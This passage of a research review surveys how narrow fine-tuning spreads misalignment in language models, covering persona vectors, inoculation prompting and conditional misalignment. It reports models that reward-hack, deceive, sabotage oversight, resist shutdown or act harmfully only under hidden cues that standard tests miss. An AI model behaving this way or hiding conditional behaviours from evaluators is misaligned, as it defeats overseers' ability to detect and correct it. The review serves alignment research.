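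However, when a person checked 220 Gemma answers that the judge model had counted as nineteenth-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Many of the rest contained old-fashioned fragments, which again appeared only in answers to Michael. The true rates for a full persona are therefore probably well below those reported, but the contrast between the names is hard to dismiss.

Such effects are hard for people to predict from reading the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built a search for small datasets that read like ordinary training material but produce an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. The search found 6,575 such datasets across eight behaviours. Machine-learning researchers scored 63% when predicting a dataset's side effect, on a test where guessing would score 50%. A leading language model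 scored 86% on the same datasets. Because the search kept only datasets that produced the behaviour, it doesn't show how common side effects are in normal training, but they do occur there. Ye and colleagues cite a set of business-skills data that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, a problem discovered only after release.

### Whether a broad change is easier to learn

One explanation for the spread is that training finds broad changes more easily than narrow ones. To give bad advice only about medicine, a model has to detect medical questions as well as change its answers. If every training example is medical, a model that gives bad advice on every subject gets the same loss.

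A simple linear model makes the argument more precise. Let the log-odds of bad advice be

log-odds = −6 + b + ws

where b is a change that applies to every question and w is a change tied to medicine. The signal s measures how strongly the model represents a question as medical, and it is 0 for all other subjects. Before training, b and w are both 0 and the rate of bad advice is 0.2%. Suppose that training raises the log-odds on medical questions to 4, a rate of 98%, and does so with the smallest possible b² + w². The general part is then

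b = 10/(1 + s²)

When s is 1, b is 5 and the rate of bad advice on other subjects rises to 27%. If the model represents medicine more weakly, so that s is 0.5, b is 8 and that rate rises to 88%. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training set forces b to stay near 0, so the whole change goes into w.

Real networks are not linear, so researchers have looked for narrow solutions directly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried 29 ways of varying the learning rate during training, on one model and one subject. None gave a similar or lower training loss together with better behaviour elsewhere. That fits the argument, but developers can change more than the learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues got less spread at the same rate of unsafe advice by training only the last layers, so narrower solutions exist, even if ordinary training tends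 not to produce them.

When trained on old bird names alone, the small models hardly changed on other subjects, although nothing in the data discouraged a broad solution. Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, which penalises large weights much as the linear model above does. In their original examples, a request for a bird and the name Michael always occur together, and the penalty favours linking the old-fashioned answers to the request. When the training set also includes James and Alice asking for birds and getting modern names, Michael becomes the better predictor. Since that name can appear in front of any question, the model then gives nineteenth-century answers on other subjects too. Whether the easiest solution is broad or narrow evidently depends on what else is in the training set.

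### Characters that fit the data

Ease of learning doesn't explain why training on insecure code leads to talk of killing people rather than, say, careless arithmetic. One explanation, from the persona selection model, is that each training example is evidence about the character who wrote it, and a character who hides flaws in a stranger's code is more likely than most to be malicious.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found some direct signs of such characters. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model then sometimes referred in its written reasoning to a "bad boy persona" or to "AntiGPT". It did this on many more prompts than a model rewarded for correct answers. Misalignment spread to other subjects even though scores carry little information. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps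 because the model already contains a representation of it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject this explanation. In their view, the trained behaviour spreads to whatever resembles the training data. They took 822 prompts from real users and measured how far each lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations, using

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

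Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code or bad advice and scored how evil their answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil score. The original models showed almost no such pattern, with a correlation of −0.07. Models given an evil persona in the prompt did not show it either. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning does something different from switching persona.

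The format of the data mattered as well as its content. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code with the same meaning reduced misalignment, and format changes of this kind reduced it by 52.5% on average. Different datasets also shifted the model's activations in different directions. In an Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

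The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer with the best result. For the three advice datasets, nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something evil. The differences between datasets count more against the idea that all misaligned models share one evil persona than against the idea of personas in general. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice, so different data may favour different characters. This does not explain the effect of distance, since a character that had completely replaced the Assistant should appear just as often in answers to distant prompts.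 A partial replacement, in which the new character is more likely to appear in familiar contexts, would fit better. Zhao and colleagues found something similar for system prompts, where behaviour learned under one persona spread more widely if that persona was already close to the default.

### Links formed by earlier training

If personas carry behaviours with them, the links between those behaviours presumably come from text in which the same people show both. *Behavioral Couplings* tested this by creating such links on purpose. The researchers invented three characters, each with two unrelated habits. One, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from keeping human friends. For each character, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 1,000 documents in the style of encyclopedia entries, news articles, fiction and other genres. The researchers mixed these with ordinary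 web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B to predict the text word by word, as in pretraining.

The second stage fine-tuned the models on questions and answers that showed only the first habit. A model trained to explain science like a rubber duck also urged users to let their friendships drift away. Across the three characters and both models, the second habit appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It stayed at 0% in models that went through only one of the two stages, so someone testing a model after training on the documents alone would have seen no sign of it.

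A prompt could also reveal the link between the two habits. The researchers gave the document-trained Qwen model system prompts that asked for the first habit without mentioning the second. They also tried activation steering towards the first habit.

| Character | First habit | Second habit | Rate of second habit, prompted for the first | Highest rate of second habit, steered towards the first |
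|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | 56% | 60% |
| Quanquer | Is interested in quantum mechanics | Wants to conquer humanity | 47% | 90% |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages friendships | 45% | 70% |

The same prompts produced the second habit in 0% of answers from a model without the documents. This is some of the clearest evidence that prompts and fine-tuning can draw on the same associations. The second habit still reached 60% to 80% at the best settings after the researchers removed the overlap between the steering directions for the two habits, which suggests that the overlap alone does not explain the result.

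The links were fairly specific. When the team trained the document-trained Qwen model on a habit similar to the linked one, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the second habit appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with at least 49% after training on the linked habit itself. The Acaciawl result is weaker evidence of this, because the instructions for writing the documents specified that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. The documents may therefore have taught the model when not to show the second habit.

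Links could also form a chain. The researchers added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document mentioned both rubber ducks and whisky, but after training on rubber-duck explanations, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers. The figures for the other two characters were 71% and 100%. Training the model beforehand not to show the second habit kept that habit at 0%, but this helps only developers who already know which habit to look for.

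Normal pretraining contains nothing nearly as concentrated as a thousand documents about one invented character, and the test questions made it easy for the model to show each habit. The experiment therefore shows that training on text can create such links, but not that pretraining linked insecure code to malice in this way.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant axis

Persona vectors can show what fine-tuning has changed besides the trained behaviour. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarises their work. The change in a model's average projection onto the vector v for a trait shows how far fine-tuning has moved the model along that trait. These vectors predicted the personality changes that followed narrow fine-tuning, and subtracting the vector for evil suppressed misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* points out that if fine-tuning only added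 a constant multiple of v to the activations, it would be the same as steering. This constant would affect every prompt, which would explain why the change is broad but not why Li and colleagues found a weaker effect on distant prompts, so fine-tuning must also do something more selective.

The directions form long before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits at successive stages of OLMo 3's pretraining and found that even vectors from early in pretraining could steer the finished assistant. A short round of fine-tuning therefore doesn't need to build a trait from nothing.

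The OpenAI team searched for relevant directions without choosing the traits in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most in misaligned models and steered GPT-4o with each. Ten were especially effective at producing or suppressing misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm.

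The rise in the toxic-persona feature's activity perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models in the set the team examined. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already noticeably more active but the measured rate of misalignment was still 0%, so a developer who relied on sampled answers would have missed the change.

Lu and colleagues measured how far a model has moved from its usual character. Their Assistant axis is the model's average activation as the default assistant minus its average activation over all the roles it fully plays. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie towards the Assistant end, and ghosts, hermits and bards lie at the other. Among traits, "grounded" and "flexible" are near the Assistant end, while "enigmatic" and "subversive" are far from it. The axis was similar in all three model families, which suggests that it is not specific to one company's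 training.

Moving a model along the axis changed many behaviours together. A small push away from the Assistant made models more willing to take on another identity completely, such as by claiming to be a lawyer instead of an AI that can give legal information. A large push often produced a mystical or theatrical way of speaking. Conversations could cause a similar drift. In one, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the Assistant as a simulated user described emotional distress, and it ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis reduced such responses without making the model less capable. These experiments changed the activations or the conversation, not the weights. They make it plausible that fine-tuning could alter a whole character by a shift in one direction, but they don't show how often it does.

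### Traces in unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning also has effects unrelated to a model's character. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some had learned to give bad advice, some had learned a secret word for a guessing game, and one had learned a love of cats from sequences of numbers. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the training, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens.

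The researchers then translated the differences into words. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". Adding a difference back to the activations also moved the model's answers toward the topic of its training. When the researchers did this to the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

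To check that they were not reading too much into these clues, Minder and colleagues gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With the clues and five test prompts, GPT-5 identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. Without the clues, it did so for 39%, even with 50 test prompts.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset is about the same thing, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. The team tested this by replacing the part of the activations that carried this constant signal with the original model's. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models, but improved predictions on ordinary web text in two of them.

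Mixing other text into the training set reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of web text and false facts, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. The models also learned the false facts less well, particularly Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic test cases for how post-training changes a model, and recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible. In a forum post on the same work, they leave open whether emergent misalignment partly depends on this constant signal. Most of the evidence on emergent misalignment comes from such narrow datasets.

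### Models that hardly changed

Mixing in other data can also limit the spread of behaviour. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Ordinary conversations made up half of each dataset. Only one model, a Qwen3-8B trained on financial advice, became significantly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%. Researchers disagree about whether added data prevents misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to how models are tested, because longer test prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment in two Qwen models.

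The model matters at least as much as the data. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, only two very large open-weight models became consistently misaligned, and misalignment correlated with size at 0.67. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relationship with size among eight open-weight models. One of the newest, Qwen3.8-27B, showed almost no change on any dataset, possibly because its design differs from that of most language models. All eight became less coherent after training, so some of what looks like misalignment in weaker models may be a loss of ability. Dickson's study of open-weight models found misaligned answers in well under 1% of cases, although this was about ten times the rate before training.

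Training can also make a model misaligned in only some ways, which can still be harmful. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks, it scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but on other tests it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

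## When behaviour trained under a cue appears without it

In November 2025, soon after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI investigated complaints that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. It found that, among other habits, ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often. Use of both words rose again with GPT-5.4. In April 2026, OpenAI traced most uses of "goblin" to "Nerdy", a personality users could choose, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere.

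The playful prompt only partly caused the rise in creature words. OpenAI compared answers with and without creature words that the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets. The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

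A behaviour can spread in this way and still look confined to the prompt. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 8% of answers with the prompt and 0.1% without it, and training doubles both rates. The rate rises by 8 percentage points with the prompt and only 0.1 without it, but the increases in log-odds are almost equal (0.8 and 0.7), as they would be if training had changed a prior that both contexts share.

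OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward made the model mention goblins more often, and some of those answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which increased the mentions further. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

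OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, that suppresses these mentions. The instruction is what philosophers call a mask, because it hides the tendency without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

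The account includes no training run without the Nerdy reward and gives no absolute rates. The parallel rise makes leakage from the Nerdy training the most likely explanation, but the published figures can't show how much of the later growth came from the reward and how much from the recycled answers.

### The narrowness score

Zhao and colleagues trained small models to mention goblins, among other behaviours, to find out why some behaviours stay with their training prompt and others spread. In their persona hierarchy model, a default persona influences the AI's behaviour in every context, and particular prompts add local personas to it. If the training prompt leaves the AI close to its default, training changes the default persona and the behaviour spreads. If the prompt evokes a very different character, training mostly changes that local persona. The idea of a shared default persona came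 from a model they trained to accept harmful requests, which still accepted 26.2% of them when instructed to refuse.

To measure spread, the team defined a narrowness score:

narrowness(s) = B(s, s) − average of B(o, s) over the other prompts o

B(o, s) is the rate at which a model trained with prompt s shows the behaviour under prompt o. Narrowness is B(s, s) minus the average of B(o, s) over other prompts, excluding those that ask for the behaviour. If a model trained with the sailor prompt mentions the sea in 90% of answers with that prompt and 20% on average without it, the narrowness is 70 points. A score near zero can mean that the behaviour spread everywhere or that the model never learned it, so the score can only be interpreted alongside the rates.

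The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of four behaviours under each of 15 prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included a generic helpful-assistant line, a secretary, an angel and a string of random characters. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, sycophancy and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Before fine-tuning, they ran each model on 10,000 web texts under each prompt and averaged the activations at the last input token. They measured a prompt's distance from the default as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its average and the average with no system prompt, taken over a band of middle layers.

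Training under more distant prompts gave narrower behaviour. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47. Zhao and colleagues caution that the strength of the relationship varies between behaviours. They regard distance as a way to rank training prompts, not to predict how far a given behaviour will spread.

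They then used activation patching to find which parts of the text a trained behaviour depended on. While the fine-tuned model read a prompt, they replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model, either at the system prompt or at the chat template's markers that open the assistant's turn. For goblins, patching the system prompt removed much of the behaviour from narrow models, while patching the markers did little. The model trained under the generic helpful-assistant line showed the reverse. In a reward-hacking model trained under the same line, patching the markers at a single middle layer cut hacking from 72% to 46%. Because the markers are the same in every conversation, a behaviour that depends on them is likely to persist when the system prompt changes.

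### Earlier training under the default context

Developers train a model in several stages, often under different prompts. To imitate this, Zhao and colleagues trained a model with no system prompt to mention goblins, then trained it again on the same behaviour under one of three personas. The table gives average rates of goblin mentions.

| Training | Under the second-stage persona | Under other prompts |
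|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A first stage of training under the default prompt reduced the narrowness of the second stage from 63.5 points to 4.8, and from 51.0 to 5.8 for reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues conclude that earlier training under the default prompt makes the effects of later training spread more widely.

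The goblin figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. After the first stage, goblins already appeared in 46.4% of answers under other prompts, so most of the 68.0% predates the second stage. The remaining rise also does not show that the second stage's effects spread more than usual. Going from 46.4% to 68.0% adds 0.9 to the log-odds, which would raise a rate of 0.2% to only 0.5%. The second stage could therefore have changed the log-odds equally in both cases and still produced very different percentages.

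Results with two different behaviours avoid much of this problem. After a first stage of training on goblins, the narrowness of sycophancy training fell from 20.7 to 7.4, although the effect varied between pairs of behaviours. The team also changed the distance directly, using 8,000 web texts to train a model to respond under a playful-mentor prompt as it would with no system prompt. This lowered the narrowness of later training under that prompt from 18.5 to −0.1 for reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

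As a control, the researchers aligned one persona with another, neither of which was used in the later training. Narrowness still fell to 16.9 for sycophancy and rose to 26.0 for reward hacking, so an unrelated first round of training can evidently move the score by seven to nine points. The small change for goblins is therefore weak evidence that closeness to the default matters, but the larger changes for the other two behaviours are good evidence that it does.

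The playful-mentor prompt repeats the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and goblin mentions trained under it stayed narrow, with a score of 61.9. This is consistent with OpenAI's report of a proportional rise outside the Nerdy context, because a rare word can become several times more common without much effect on a score measured in percentage points.

### A penalty that protects the default

If leakage comes from changes to a shared default, a developer can try to hold that default in place. Zhao and colleagues call their method persona-preserving regularisation. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

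loss = loss on the training examples + D( p₀(answer | default prompt) ‖ p(answer | default prompt) )

As in context distillation, p₀ is the original model, p is the model in training and D measures how much their probabilities differ. The penalty applies only under the default prompt, so the model can change freely under the training prompt. Mixing the original model's default answers with the new training examples has a similar effect.

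The team tested the penalty in an unfavourable case, with the generic helpful-assistant line as the training prompt.

| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, no penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Training prompt, with penalty | Other prompts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
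| Llama 3.1 8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

The penalty applied to only one prompt but reduced the behaviour under a wide range of them, which is some of the best evidence for a shared default. Llama's 24.5% shows that the protection was incomplete.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty also reduced the behaviour under the training prompt. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B difficult programming problems with a grader that the model could fool by supplying its own test. After standard training, the model cheated in 41.8–54.7% of answers, depending on the prompt, including 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the exploit so rare during training that the reward seldom reinforced it. In supervised training, by contrast, every example demonstrates the behaviour.

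The benefit to accuracy is less certain. Under the training prompt, the share of problems solved rose from 38.0% to 45.4% with standard training and to 44.2% with the penalty. A more conventional penalty, applied under the training prompt itself, also eliminated cheating but raised the share to only 40.7%. These are averages of three runs on 150 problems, with standard deviations of up to 6.3 points. With no system prompt, standard training did not improve on the original 43.3%.

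All these experiments used a fixed system prompt as the context. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to contexts that build up over several turns, or come from a document or from how a user frames a request.

In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty confines a behaviour to its cue without removing it, which can be dangerous if the behaviour is harmful. The team trained Llama on risky financial advice, with an arbitrary marker such as a code or a date in every system prompt. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 28–49% of the time when the marker was absent. The penalty cut this to 2–5%, but the rate with the marker present stayed at about 60%. A tester who used only prompts without the marker would therefore find little wrong with the penalised model.

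### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also limit leakage by changing the training prompt instead of the loss. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when training ends. The additive equation for log-odds gives a reason to expect this to work, because training has to supply only the part of the behaviour that the prompt does not.

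Suppose a model mentions the sea in 1% of its answers (log-odds of −4.6), and training continues until it does so in 99% of its answers under the training prompt (log-odds of 4.6). Together, the prompt and the training must raise the log-odds by 9.2.

| Training prompt | Added by the prompt | Added by training | Rate after the prompt is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.2 | 99% |
| Sailor prompt | 5 | 4.2 | 40% |
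| Stronger sailor prompt | 9 | 0.2 | 1% |

The more strongly the instruction brings out the behaviour before training, the less training has to change the default. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising to the model, which reduces the pressure to change its behaviour everywhere.

In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When every training example carried an instruction to speak Spanish, the model afterwards answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model afterwards answered in Spanish with ordinary lettering. Training with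 the Spanish instruction also weakened the habit of writing in capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in Qwen2.5-7B.

The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment. One general instruction describing a malicious character worked for models trained on insecure code, reward hacking and even harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in their training data. Tan and colleagues also defended a model against a planted trigger, using an instruction that mentioned an unusual token without saying which one.

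Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the same time in *Inoculation Prompting* and tested it on reward hacking, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings without much loss of the wanted skill. Instructions that brought out a behaviour more strongly before training tended to protect better against it, which fits the reasoning in the table. The correlations were 0.57 for reward hacking in Mixtral, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for the reviews. The exception was reward hacking in a base version of Qwen 2, where no instruction produced any hacking before training, yet several protected against it.

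In the sycophancy experiment, replacing one verb in an instruction with a near-synonym removed much of the instruction's effect. Preliminary tests on reward hacking and toxicity suggested that inoculation's protection weakens as training continues, perhaps because training overrides how the model originally interpreted the instruction. Inoculation also made two of the six models tested more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour on request.

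A model that rarely shows the unwanted behaviour may not show the wanted behaviour either. In the sycophancy data, users proposed solutions to arithmetic problems. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on a version of the test rebuilt to prevent shortcuts, inoculated models rarely both rejected a user's false claim and gave the correct answer.

The largest reported use of inoculation is in Anthropic's training of Claude. According to *Conditional misalignment*, the company found that inoculation cut the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90% in its production reinforcement learning. In a reinforcement-learning test by Zhao and colleagues, inoculated models still cheated in 23% of answers with no system prompt and up to 45% under other prompts, and the results varied widely between runs. Anthropic's figure measures the wider misalignment that follows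 from cheating, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted the cheating itself.

### How much the instruction's content matters

An inoculated model is trained with one prompt and used with another, and that change alone could keep a behaviour from appearing. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can make a trait depend on that prompt, so that the trait does not generalise to contexts without it. This effect, which they call conditionalisation, applies to wanted as well as unwanted traits. Using many rephrasings of the instruction reduces it and can restore the wanted traits, but often brings back the unwanted ones too. They could not determine how much of inoculation's effect comes from conditionalisation, and they think the share depends strongly on the setup.

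It is unlikely to be the whole effect. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues tried a placebo instruction that closely resembled an effective one but did not mention any flaw in the code. The placebo did not prevent emergent misalignment. In reward-hacking experiments by Wichers and colleagues, unrelated instructions also did much worse than relevant ones.

Researchers originally thought the instruction's content matters because it gives permission, so the model learns that it is obeying a request and not that it should misbehave. In the forum discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of that project proposes instead that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data. Suppose the instruction produces cheating in 95% of answers, but only 60% of the training examples contain cheating. Training under the instruction will then reduce cheating, so we would not expect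 it to strengthen a cheating persona.

### Conditional misalignment

Some harmless prompts produce misalignment in an inoculated model but not in the original model. This contradicts the additive equation, in which removing the instruction leaves only the small change that training made to the default, and other prompts have the same effect as before training. *Conditional misalignment* uses its title to mean misalignment that appears only when the context contains some reminder of the training data, and shows that several standard remedies for emergent misalignment do not remove it.

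One such remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked general questions unrelated to programming. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, misaligned answers stayed at or below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that required answers in a code-like format. The rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture, and 25.0% and 43.3% with 90%.

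The same thing happened when the cue was a subject instead of a format. In a set of 6,000 generated recipes, every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions and was as truthful as before. On maritime versions of three of the questions, it gave misaligned answers 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time.

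The linear model of emergent misalignment predicts this outcome, because good examples on other subjects confine the change to contexts that resemble the bad examples. It does not account for how broad the behaviour becomes once the cue is present. As well as writing bad code or bad recipes, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on subjects unrelated to the training.

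Asking for the bad behaviour in training similarly affects when it appears later. Models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes had seemed free of emergent misalignment. But the GPT-4.1 versions gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when tested with a similar educational framing, while versions trained on secure code stayed near zero. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

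The researchers trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculation instruction. With no system prompt, these copies showed almost no misalignment, but several harmless prompts that mentioned neither code nor malice brought it back. The original model and one trained on secure code stayed aligned under the same prompts.

The researchers also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona. The training data mixed biographical facts in a distinctive format with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model identified as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in that format. Inoculation suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs when there was no system prompt, but restoring the training instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Prompts that resembled the instruction also brought the persona back, as did some with the opposite meaning and some that shared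 only a few common words with it. Results varied greatly between runs, and under one harmless prompt some models never identified as Hitler while others did so 90% of the time.

This resembles the separation in the tagged model of Berczi and colleagues, which seemed to keep different odds for tagged and untagged text, but here the boundary was blurred. The boundary also depended on how the instruction was worded. With a different wording, inoculation suppressed the persona in every run, and the persona returned only under prompts very close to the training prompt.

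Most of these experiments trained a model on answers it had not written, whereas in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own. To see whether this difference explains Anthropic's better results, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself under the inoculation instruction, restoring that instruction later produced misalignment in 11.6% of answers to general questions, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Prompts similar or opposite to the instruction no longer had any effect on the model trained on its own answers. But training on its own answers helped little with Qwen3-32B.

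Including written reasoning in the training answers also reduced misalignment. Under the restored instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time when trained on plain answers from another model, and 3.1% when the training answers included reasoning. One explanation is that the reasoning attributes the false answer to the request. But the rate was 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only its empty markers, so most of the improvement did not depend on the reasoning text. They did not test full reinforcement learning.

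### Which contexts bring the behaviour back

A newly invented word might mark the training context more cleanly than an inoculation instruction that shares words and meanings with everyday prompts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems behave badly in a special mode named by the new token and well everywhere else. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 examples of risky advice, with the new token in every system prompt, and then tested it without the token.

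Risky answers to questions like those in the training data fell to 21%, compared with 49% in a model that had the same system prompts but had not read the documents. Across six broader tests, misalignment fell from 41% to 17%. The comparison model's high rates are evidence against a pure conditionalisation account, because a tag with no learned meaning gave no protection. But documents that tied the mode to harmless habits, such as relating everything to baking, also gave some protection, so the tag's meaning can't explain the whole effect either.

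The behaviour still appeared without the token. When O'Brien and colleagues replaced the token with three ordinary words with related meanings, risky advice rose from 21% to between 38% and 51%, and broader misalignment from 17% to between 27% and 37%. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the same prompts had caused almost no misalignment, so the words became cues only through training. The method was also hard to tune. It worked inconsistently in a smaller and a larger model of the same family, and protection weakened when the researchers used much more than 300 million tokens of documents. Ordinary inoculation prompting was better at preventing risky advice and about as good at preventing broader misalignment.

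Similarity in wording or meaning does not reliably predict which prompts will revive a behaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) compared it with similarity in the model's internal activations. They inoculated Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters against five kinds of harmful advice. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction restored. For a range of other system prompts, they recorded the activations just before the model began its answer and calculated their cosine similarity to the average activations during inoculated training.

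| Behaviour and model | Rank correlation with activation similarity | Rank correlation with text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Textual similarity to the training instruction did not help predict when a model would write in capital letters. A prompt that forbids capitals is worded much like that instruction, while a prompt that asks for an announcement is not, even though announcements are often written in capitals.

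Kwon and colleagues tested only one family of models and two behaviours, and they did not test whether changing the activations changes the behaviour. Their finding fits well with that of Zhao and colleagues, who used a similar measure before training. A behaviour seems to spread to contexts that the model represents similarly to the training context. If those include the default context, users will see the behaviour in ordinary conversations. A developer who has the training data could use the measure to choose test prompts, but an outside tester would not have the training context needed for the comparison.

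### Improved forms of inoculation

Supporters of inoculation can reply that a lower default rate is worth having even if some contexts still bring the behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* accepts this, as long as developers don't assume the behaviour is gone because standard tests don't detect it. Other researchers have tried to reduce the leakage.

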